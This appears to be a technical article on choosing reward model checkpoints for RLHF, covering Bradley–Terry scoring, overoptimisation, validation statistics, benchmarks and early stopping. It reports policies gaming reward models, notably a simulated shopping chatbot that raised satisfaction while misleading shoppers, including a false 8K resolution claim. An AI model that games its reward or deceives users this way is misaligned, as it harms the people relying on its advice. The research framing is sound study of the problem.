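# Selecting reward model checkpoints when the real target cannot be measured

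## What is being chosen and why its target cannot be measured

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and later chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer requests. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

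The second step usually produces more than one reward model. A team that varies the training settings and saves checkpoints during training may have dozens, all fitted to much the same preferences, and has to pick one for the third step.

### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better of the two. To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

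P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two responses in a pair score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.69 that a person prefers the first response. The training loss for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the first response and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

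Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and nobody can choose a reward model by how high its scores are. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero before comparing the models.

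Reward models usually have a small extra layer on top of a language model that turns its internal state at the end of the response into the score. Some newer ones, called generative reward models, write out a verdict, "A" or "B", instead. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this type in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

### What the score does to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses still differ from the policy's ordinary output, and the standard measure of that difference is the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the optimised policy than under the starting policy, averaged over the optimised policy's responses.

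For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank everything the policy might write by score, and give each response a position between 0 and 1. A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal chance. The best of n draws lands at or below position u with probability uⁿ, which makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to land at u itself. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

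For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It grows slowly with n, reaching about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with only two possible answers, both equally likely. Best-of-n can move this policy by at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when the n responses rarely include duplicates, as one would expect with long answers. It does not depend on the reward model, so two reward models get the same figure at the same n, which makes them easier to compare.

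Policy-gradient training changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes each response more or less probable according to how far its score is above or below a baseline. The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average score of all the responses to the prompt, then divides by their standard deviation. If four responses score 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0, the best is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 above its RLOO baseline and the worst is 0.8 below its own.

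Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually add a penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, reference model),

where the reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, most often the policy as it stood before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, as Beirami and colleagues note: multiply the reference model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), then rescale. In their PPO runs Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set β to 0.05. At that value a gap of 0.8 between two responses multiplies the odds between them by e¹⁶, or nearly nine million. Real runs stop far short of the exact solution, but a small penalty clearly leaves a policy a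 lot of room to follow a reward model into its mistakes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses rather than on scores. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model. The preference pairs can still come from a reward model. In the online version that Raychev and colleagues used, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt and the reward model labels one as preferred.

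### The candidates

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and the settings they varied give a fair picture of what a developer chooses among. They trained for one, two or three epochs (passes over the data), at learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. They started from different base models, and from the same base model at different stages of its own training. They used a mixture of 270,000 pairs with labels from GPT-4o, another of 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets, or both. They also varied the random seed. A developer can also choose among checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during a single run.

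The choice of reward model can matter a good deal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and running the same RLHF recipe with each. The policy trained with the 7-billion model raised its scores by writing longer answers, while response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion model. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was around 3% higher with the larger model, but the choice changed results on code by less than 1%. Few teams have the resources to test this by training a policy for every candidate, and Malik and colleagues ran PPO with only 17 reward models.

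### Three things the target can mean

The target is what people want from the policy. This can mean at least three different things, some of which can be observed more fully than others.

One possible target is the label that a rater gave. It is fully observable because it is in the dataset, but collecting it costs money. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of human and machine-made training data, estimates $1.30 per human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Lambert gives a range from about $1 to more than $10, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. A thousand labelled pairs for testing might therefore cost from $100 to $10,000, which most teams can afford. Collecting human labels throughout a training run costs much more. In the runs of Raychev and colleagues,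 the policy wrote up to 192 pairs of responses at each step, for about 460 steps. At $1.30 a label, having people compare every pair would have cost roughly $115,000, and each further candidate would need its own run.

The target can also mean the judgement that a careful and informed person would reach. Gao and colleagues note that labels can differ from what people actually intend, a problem their own experiments leave out. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. The same can happen with text. Many of the wrong answers in the factuality part of RewardBench 2 contain subtle errors deep inside a long response, and a rater who spends ten seconds on a pair will not find them. Developers can get better labels, closer to the careful judgement, by paying for experts, time and sources, but these are still labels, and the price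 per pair rises towards that of an hour of professional work.

Finally, the target can mean what serves people once the policy is in use. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a small market in which this quantity can be computed. A chatbot advises a shopper on three products, and only the chatbot sees the full table of features. A shopper who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a $400 product would have done gets 0.8. They trained the chatbot with PPO on preferences expressed right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell, eventually below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the chatbot assured a shopper that two products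 had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

A language model played both shopper and rater in that training, so the result shows that satisfaction and benefit can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do in real products. Outside a simulation, developers can see the benefit only after release, when people have acted on the advice and experienced the consequences. Companies collect some hints sooner, such as when users regenerate an answer, close the tab or write an angry message, which are examples Lambert mentions. But these hints still arrive only after the developer has chosen a reward model and trained a policy with it.

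### The selection problem

Suppose there are K candidates, r₁ to r_K, a starting policy π₀ and a fixed training procedure T. Training with candidate k produces the policy π_k = T(π₀, r_k). Write r* for the true reward, a function that would score any response by the target in whichever sense one has settled on, and J(π) for the average true reward of the responses that policy π writes. The problem is to choose the candidate with the smallest regret:

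regret(k) = (highest J among π₁ … π_K) − J(π_k).

If r* were available, selection would only require the money to train K policies, score their responses with r* and keep the best. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) describes the true reward as "generally inaccessible", and nobody can query it for even one response.

They also define regret more strictly, comparing the trained policy with the best policy of any kind within the same KL divergence of the starting point. They divide the shortfall in true reward by the difference between the best and worst policies within that limit. If those policies range from −1.0 to 2.0 in true reward and the trained one reaches 1.4, its regret is 0.6/3.0, or 0.2. Nobody can search through all those policies either, so their experiments use the gain in true reward from training on the candidate, divided by the gain from training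 on the true reward itself with identical settings. They can compute this ratio only because a second reward model, a gold model, stands in for r*. When all the candidates are poor, the best one has no regret relative to the others but may have a great deal under the stricter definition.

The formula rightly includes the starting policy and the training procedure. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue from a theoretical analysis of policy-gradient training that the value of an imperfect reward depends heavily on the policy it trains and the algorithm that applies it. The best candidate for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another.

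### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation makes a wrong choice harmful. It is the stage of training at which the proxy reward (the score from the reward model in use) keeps rising while quality by the target stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise is part of the explanation. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, only half of the apparent advantage of high-scoring responses is then real, and the other half is lucky error. Such noise shrinks the gains but cannot turn them into losses.

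Gao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to drift. As training proceeds, the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on, and patterns that held in the training data stop holding. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops being useful.

Testing candidates on held-out data, the usual way to select a model, is unreliable for reward models. A bank choosing software to read the amounts on handwritten cheques can test each program on a few thousand cheques it kept aside and take the one with the fewest errors. This works because next month's cheques will resemble the test cheques and a clerk can say what each amount really is. A reward model meets neither condition. Its test pairs contain responses from existing models, but it will have to score a policy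 that does not exist yet and that its own scores will shape, so each candidate will face different responses. The answers in the test are raters' labels, so a candidate that has learned the raters' mistakes will do better on it. Held-out tests are meant to catch overfitting, which Lambert distinguishes from overoptimisation. An overfitted model fails on fresh examples of the task it learned, while an overoptimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, which never quite matched what its developers wanted. Ten times as many test pairs would measure agreement with the raters more precisely but would not solve either problem.

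## Measuring held-out preference accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of preference pairs kept out of training on which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Developers usually start with it because it is quick to measure and exposes reward models that are plainly bad. Malik and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes to run on RewardBench 2, a public test with 1,865 prompts. The result is useful only if the test pairs are new to the model and the accuracy gap between two candidates is larger than chance would produce.

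### Building the validation set

Preference datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released about 40,000 human comparisons. Its training set has 36,299 usable comparisons but only 22,756 different prompts, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026). A random split of these pairs would put many prompts in both the training and held-out sets. A reward model could then score well by memorizing what kind of answer won for a prompt, which would not help on new prompts.

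The remedy is to split the data by prompt. For one of their analyses, Khorasani and colleagues merged the released files, removed duplicates and ran each whole conversation through a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. They used this number to assign 19,816 prompts to training, 2,476 to development and 2,476 to a locked test set, keeping all comparisons for a prompt in the same part.

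A hash only catches exact copies, since one extra space changes the hash. To find near-duplicates, developers have to look for long runs of shared words or for prompts with very similar embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). They then keep each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split. They should run the same search against the tests they plan to use on the trained policy. Malik and colleagues checked the RewardBench 2 prompts against 20 such tests and made sure none overlapped.

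Developers compare candidates on the development part, called the validation set here, and score only the final choice on the locked set. Khorasani and colleagues' code dropped the locked labels before reading the data, so nobody could look at them by accident.

Measuring preference accuracy requires a rule for ties in the human labels. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could not call a tie, because they had to give each pair a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three ratings that agreed best and rounded the result. Ratings of 1, −1 and −1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair counts as a tie even though two of the three raters preferred the same response. Ties made up about 6% of the training comparisons in HelpSteer3 and 22% in its predecessor HelpSteer2, going by Khorasani and colleagues' counts before and after removing them. Most developers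 leave ties out of the accuracy, since neither answer is right. This makes the test easier than the reward model's actual task, because a policy's responses to one prompt are often nearly equal in quality. It helps to report how many ties there were and how far apart the candidate scored the responses in them. If the candidate itself gives both responses the same score, it is fair to give it half a point.

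A single overall figure can also hide a weak domain. *DualEval* (2026) reports a public reward model that agreed with people on 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs. Its overall accuracy was 61.9% across all 891 pairs, or 63.3% with the four domains weighted equally. Developers should weight the domains to match the prompts the policy will receive, and report the number of pairs beside each figure. The mathematics result, for example, rests on 120 pairs and has a standard error of about 4 points.

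### Accuracy, loss and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the validation loss (the training loss computed on held-out pairs) also depends on how much higher. Suppose candidates A and B both get 70% of pairs right, but A always separates the two scores by 0.8 and B by 3. A's average loss is 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1.17, or 0.61. B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.05, or 0.95. B's loss is higher than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score, even though B is as accurate as A. A few confident mistakes can dominate the loss, and some of these apparent mistakes will be pairs with wrong labels.

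*RewardUQ* (2026) calls a reward model well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a probability p of being preferred, people prefer that response in a fraction p of them. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The pairs are sorted into bins by predicted probability, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean prediction and the actual share, weighted by bin size. Candidate A predicts 69% and is right 70% of the time, an error of 1 point. Candidate B predicts 95% and is also right 70% of the time, an error of 25 points.

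A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to rank responses. This would be true of a model that gave 50% to every pair, as long as the responses came in random order. In practice, accuracy and calibration can improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models whose accuracy on the first RewardBench rises from 69.6% to 90.9% while the calibration error falls from 26.7% to 5.2%.

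Poor calibration is also fairly easy to repair. *WildReward* (2026) describes fitting a multiplier and an offset that turn the difference between two scores into a probability. When half the test data was used for the fit, the error on the other half was below 3%. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a high calibration error is a weak reason to reject a candidate. The multiplier matters, however, in training with a KL penalty, where doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

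Accuracy is the natural measure for ranking candidates. Loss is more useful within a single run, where a rising loss at steady accuracy suggests growing overconfidence and can help in deciding when to stop training.

### How large a gap has to be

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs as √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,000 pairs and 70% accuracy, this is √(0.21/2,000), or about 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 72%.

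Two candidates are normally scored on the same test set, and most pairs are easy for both or hard for both. Only the pairs that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of the difference in accuracy as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of such pairs and Δ is the true difference. With q = 10%, a small Δ and n = 2,000, the standard error is √(0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 points. If the candidates were scored on separate test sets of this size, it would be about 1.4 points, which is √2 times the standard error for a single candidate.

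This can change the conclusion. Suppose the candidates differ on 200 of the 2,000 pairs, with A right on 115 and B on 85. A leads by 30 pairs, or 1.5 points. That lead is about one standard error if the analysis ignores that both candidates were scored on the same pairs, and more than two if it accounts for this. McNemar's test computes the probability that 200 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 115 to 85, which is about 4%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free program that runs this test and others from a table of per-item results, so developers should save the result for every pair and not just the total.

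The same formula gives the number of pairs a comparison needs. If the candidates differ on 10% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7,800 pairs. Testing each candidate on a separate set of pairs would require about 33,000 pairs per candidate.

All this assumes that the pairs are independent. A reward model tends to get pairs from the same prompt right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs. For 2,000 pairs, with four from each of 500 prompts and a correlation of 0.3 between results within a prompt, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. Miller found larger effects in real tests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition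 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a later finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A simple way to get correct standard errors is to resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, a few thousand times and measure how much the accuracy varies.

### The best of many looks better than it is

Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and their measured accuracies differ only through independent errors. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate's measured accuracy will exceed its true accuracy by about 1.9 standard errors, or 1.9 percentage points on 2,000 pairs. Hu and Tang give 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for 16, so more than half of the overestimate for 20 candidates is already present with four.

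Real candidates share much of their error. An unlucky draw of hard pairs lowers every score without affecting which candidate wins. If any two of the 20 candidates differ in correctness on 10% of pairs, the error specific to each candidate is only about 0.5 points (0.7 divided by √2), and the winner's score is about 0.9 points too high. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured a related bias in software that searches for good models of tabular data. Across 58 datasets, picking the candidate with the best test score overstated performance by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80, much less than a single model's standard error would suggest.

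The spread of the candidates' measured accuracies also gives an estimate of how much of the winner's lead is real. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and each has a standard error of 0.5 points, their variance is 0.49, of which 0.25 is measurement error. About half the variance is then real, so a winner that leads the average candidate by 1.4 points is probably only about 0.7 points better. This correction assumes that differences between candidates are roughly normally distributed, and it is unreliable when there are few candidates.

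A validation score increasingly overstates accuracy on new data as a team keeps reusing the same validation set. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on a set of 16 questions was 13.6 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1.7 points. A team that spends weeks adjusting reward models against the same preference pairs is repeating this process more slowly, though the gap should be smaller with thousands of pairs.

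Fresh pairs remove the bias but not the noise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions gave the right gain on average, but single estimates were off by about 6 points. Scoring a reward model on 2,000 locked pairs would reduce the standard error to 1 point. This makes the reported accuracy unbiased but doesn't improve the choice of checkpoint. It also works only once, because a team that dislikes the result and goes back for another candidate is then using the locked set as a validation set.

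Scoring the default choice there too is worthwhile. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the gain over choosing by validation loss from the gain over keeping the last checkpoint, and notes that a rule can beat validation loss but still do worse than the last checkpoint.

Ranking 20 candidates involves 190 pairwise comparisons, many more than picking one. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After he corrected for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The table had only total scores, so he could not compare the models' answers question by question, which might have made some of those gaps significant.

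### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Wrong labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect candidate can show. Let a be the share of pairs on which a candidate is truly right and q the share of labels that are right. If the errors are independent, candidate and label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q = 75%, a candidate that is truly right 80% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.60 + 0.05, or 65%. One that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The 10-point gap between the first two shrinks to 5 points, so detecting it takes about four times as many pairs. If q is known, solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy.

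Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of q. Two independent raters who are each right with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 62.5% when q is 75%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test built from long research reports, three annotators with PhDs agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. If these were simple pairwise choices, the 63% figure would imply that each annotator was right about 75% of the time. The formula doesn't apply to the 85% figure, because the annotators' judgments were no longer independent after discussion.

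Agreement in other recent data depends heavily on the task and on how much the collectors filtered the data. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphics, and put the ceiling for a single rater predicting the majority at 74.1%. Their trained model reached 61.1%. A model could in principle exceed such a ceiling, since it can learn to predict the majority's preferences better than any one rater does.

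*HelpSteer2* (2024) measures agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included taking up to five ratings per response and keeping the three that agreed best. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890 with similar filtering, and Wang and colleagues also dropped pairs on which even those three ratings differed widely. This filtering removes real disagreement as well as careless ratings, so the kappa overstates how well two new raters would agree. Khorasani and colleagues found that a withheld rater in HelpSteer3-Preference sided with the others at least 96% of the time. However, they counted only cases where the others were unanimous, in data already filtered for agreement, so the 96% figure can't be used to estimate q for ordinary pairs.

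An accuracy above the ceiling is suspect. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which covers labels for emotions in text, recommends estimating the ceiling from half the raters and scoring the model against the other half. If the model still scores above the ceiling, the ceiling is too low, test labels have leaked into training, or the two measurements are not comparable.

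The correction fails when raters make systematic errors, because a candidate can learn those errors too. Suppose again that the labels are right 75% of the time and a candidate is truly right 80% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 95% if all its mistakes fall on wrongly labelled pairs, and 55% if none do. Systematic error can also reverse a ranking. If half of this candidate's mistakes coincide with the raters', it scores 75% and beats the candidate with 90% true accuracy and independent errors, which scores 70%. Raters who favour long or confident answers could easily produce this pattern, even if they agree closely with each other.

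Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model on 160,800 pairs from its training data, and the model still contradicted the human label on 26% of them. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a separate labeller, agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The paper attributes part of this to ambiguous or noisy labels. The two models may also share a bias that people lack. Having careful experts relabel a few hundred of the disputed pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

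### What RewardBench 2 and PPE measure

RewardBench 2 avoids part of the problem by using answers that are right or wrong for a stated reason. It has six domains, and about 70% of its prompts are unpublished queries that people typed to chatbots.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges agree that it is accurate |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u |
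| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority answer of several models, with a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly altered one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that scored the correct response above each incorrect one 80% of the time would score it above all three only 51% of the time.

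The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every valid answer beats every invalid one, and partly on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. If red scores 2.0, green 1.6 and brown 0.9, the gap is 0.7 and the spread is 0.4, which meets the second condition. If green scores 1.2 instead, the order is still right, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the spread of 0.8.

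The final score is an unweighted average of the domain scores, so one precise instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following. The instruction-following score has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

Wang and colleagues note that in the first RewardBench, correct mathematics answers were in a LaTeX box while incorrect ones followed the words "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the correct answer by recognising the format. The same can happen in a private validation set if the preferred responses mostly come from one model with a recognisable style.

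*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Accuracy on this part excludes ties. Frick and colleagues also turn each reward model's choices into a ranking of the 20 chatbots involved and compare it with the ranking from the votes.

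The other part measures correctness. It has 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single model, and a program has marked each response right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were right. They computed accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong response, and tracked how often the top-scoring response was right as the number of responses grew from 1 to 32. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel got 46% of the correctness pairs right, and 31% of the coding pairs.

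The best reward model agreed with only 66.6% of the votes, and a group of AI judges with only 68.6%. These figures are hard to interpret because we don't know how many of the votes are right. If 75% are right, and the judges' errors are independent of the voters', the judges are right 87% of the time. If only 70% are right, the judges are right 96% of the time and have almost no room to improve.

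The two public tests agree mainly on which reward models are bad. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's votes correlated at 0.89. But three of the 17 were made deliberately poor by training them on reversed labels. Among the nine competent models that matched the policy's model family and training prompts, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.4. The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 68.5%, agreed with 61.8% of the votes, while another that scored 60.0% agreed with 63.5%.

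## Deciding how long to train and which settings to keep

Every checkpoint saved during a training run is a candidate. Developers usually choose among them by early stopping. They test the reward model on the validation set at regular intervals, end the run once the results stop improving, and keep the checkpoint with the best result. They then use the same validation set to compare runs with different learning rates, data or base models.

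### Early stopping step by step

The developer first fixes the evaluation interval (the number of training steps between tests), the quantity to monitor (usually validation loss or accuracy) and the patience (how many tests in a row may pass without a new best result). The run then goes as follows:

1. Train for one interval and measure the monitored quantity on the validation set.
2. If the result is the best so far, save the weights and set a counter to zero.
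3. If not, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop and load the saved weights.

Suppose the patience is two and successive tests give losses of 0.60, 0.56, 0.54, 0.55, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. The loss rises at the fourth test, but training continues and the loss reaches a new low at the fifth. Training stops after the seventh test, and the developer keeps the weights from the fifth because the model has been getting worse since then. With a patience of one, training would have stopped at the fourth test and the developer would have kept the weights from the third.

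Saving checkpoints more often gives a finer choice of when to stop, but it also means comparing more of them, and the best of many results is partly luck. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, saved their models every 20 steps, with 64 pairs per step, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. They also held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which makes checkpoints easier to compare. Many recipes instead lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of the run. Halfway through a two-epoch run of that kind, the model has been trained on the data once, but its learning rate has not finished falling, so it differs from the final model of a one-epoch run. If the best checkpoint comes from halfway through, it is worth repeating the run with a schedule that ends there.

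### Why the loss can rise while accuracy holds

The checkpoint with the lowest loss is often not the one with the highest accuracy. Suppose a reward model gets the same 70% of validation pairs right after each of three epochs, while all its scores double from one epoch to the next.

| Epoch | Score gap on pairs it gets right | Score gap on pairs it gets wrong | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
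| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 70% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 70% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 70% | 0.65 |

In the third epoch, the loss on each validation pair that the model ranks correctly falls by only 0.11, because it was already close to zero, while the loss on each pair it ranks wrongly rises by 0.81. Once the model ranks nearly all the training pairs correctly, the main way left to reduce the training loss is to spread the scores further apart, which also widens the score gaps on the validation pairs it gets wrong.

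The three checkpoints in this example rank all responses identically, so best-of-n would pick the same response with any of them. Halving the third checkpoint's scores would bring its loss back to 0.48. In real runs the rankings may change too, but a developer can still recalibrate each checkpoint with a single multiplier and compare the losses again. If the loss no longer rises, later training mostly enlarged the scores. If it still rises, the model has become more wrong about particular pairs, and the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

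Response length may explain many of those pairs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed individual training pairs over five epochs on three datasets. The average score gap was near zero for most pairs. When the model strongly preferred the response that the label rejected, that response was the longer one in the overwhelming majority of cases.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the growing gaps to comparisons that occur only a few times in the data. In its example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one. If it does, nothing in the data contradicts the result, and the training loss keeps falling as response 3's lead over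 response 1 grows without limit. A policy optimised hard enough against these scores ends up always giving response 3, even though its true reward is 0.

Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, a single step of gradient descent on the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to that response's wins minus its losses. Response 1 would have about 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of 461, while the difference for response 3 would be 1. The lucky win therefore has little effect on the scores after one step, although it decides the outcome after unlimited training. The proof assumes that each response has its own independent score. A neural network may behave differently, because training it on one response can also change the scores of others.

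### The one-epoch convention

Much early work on RLHF went through the preference data only once. Malik and colleagues explain this as a way to avoid overfitting, citing, among others, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) on training language models to follow instructions, Bai and colleagues (2022) on a helpful and harmless assistant, and Touvron and colleagues (2023) on Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute to Ouyang and colleagues the more specific observation that the loss on test pairs can rise after the first epoch. A rise in test loss alone is a weak reason to stop, since accuracy may be holding steady or still improving.

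Later teams that monitored their runs often trained for longer. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Judging by the loss, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs of ordinary training, and the team used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models until validation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one to two epochs. Accuracy did not fall significantly even in their five-epoch runs.

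In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) chose two epochs for models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They held out 4,000 of their 400,000 training pairs (1%) and found that the loss on them levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in a third. When they trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, they stopped after one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting. This is plausible, since full training can change far more of the model, but their loss curves cover only the LoRA runs.

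Malik and colleagues compared training for one, two and three epochs. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model, or Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and used one of their two data mixtures. The last three columns give the average RewardBench 2 score.

| Base model | Training pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 270,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
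| Tulu | 270,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu | 270,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu | 80,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | 270,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

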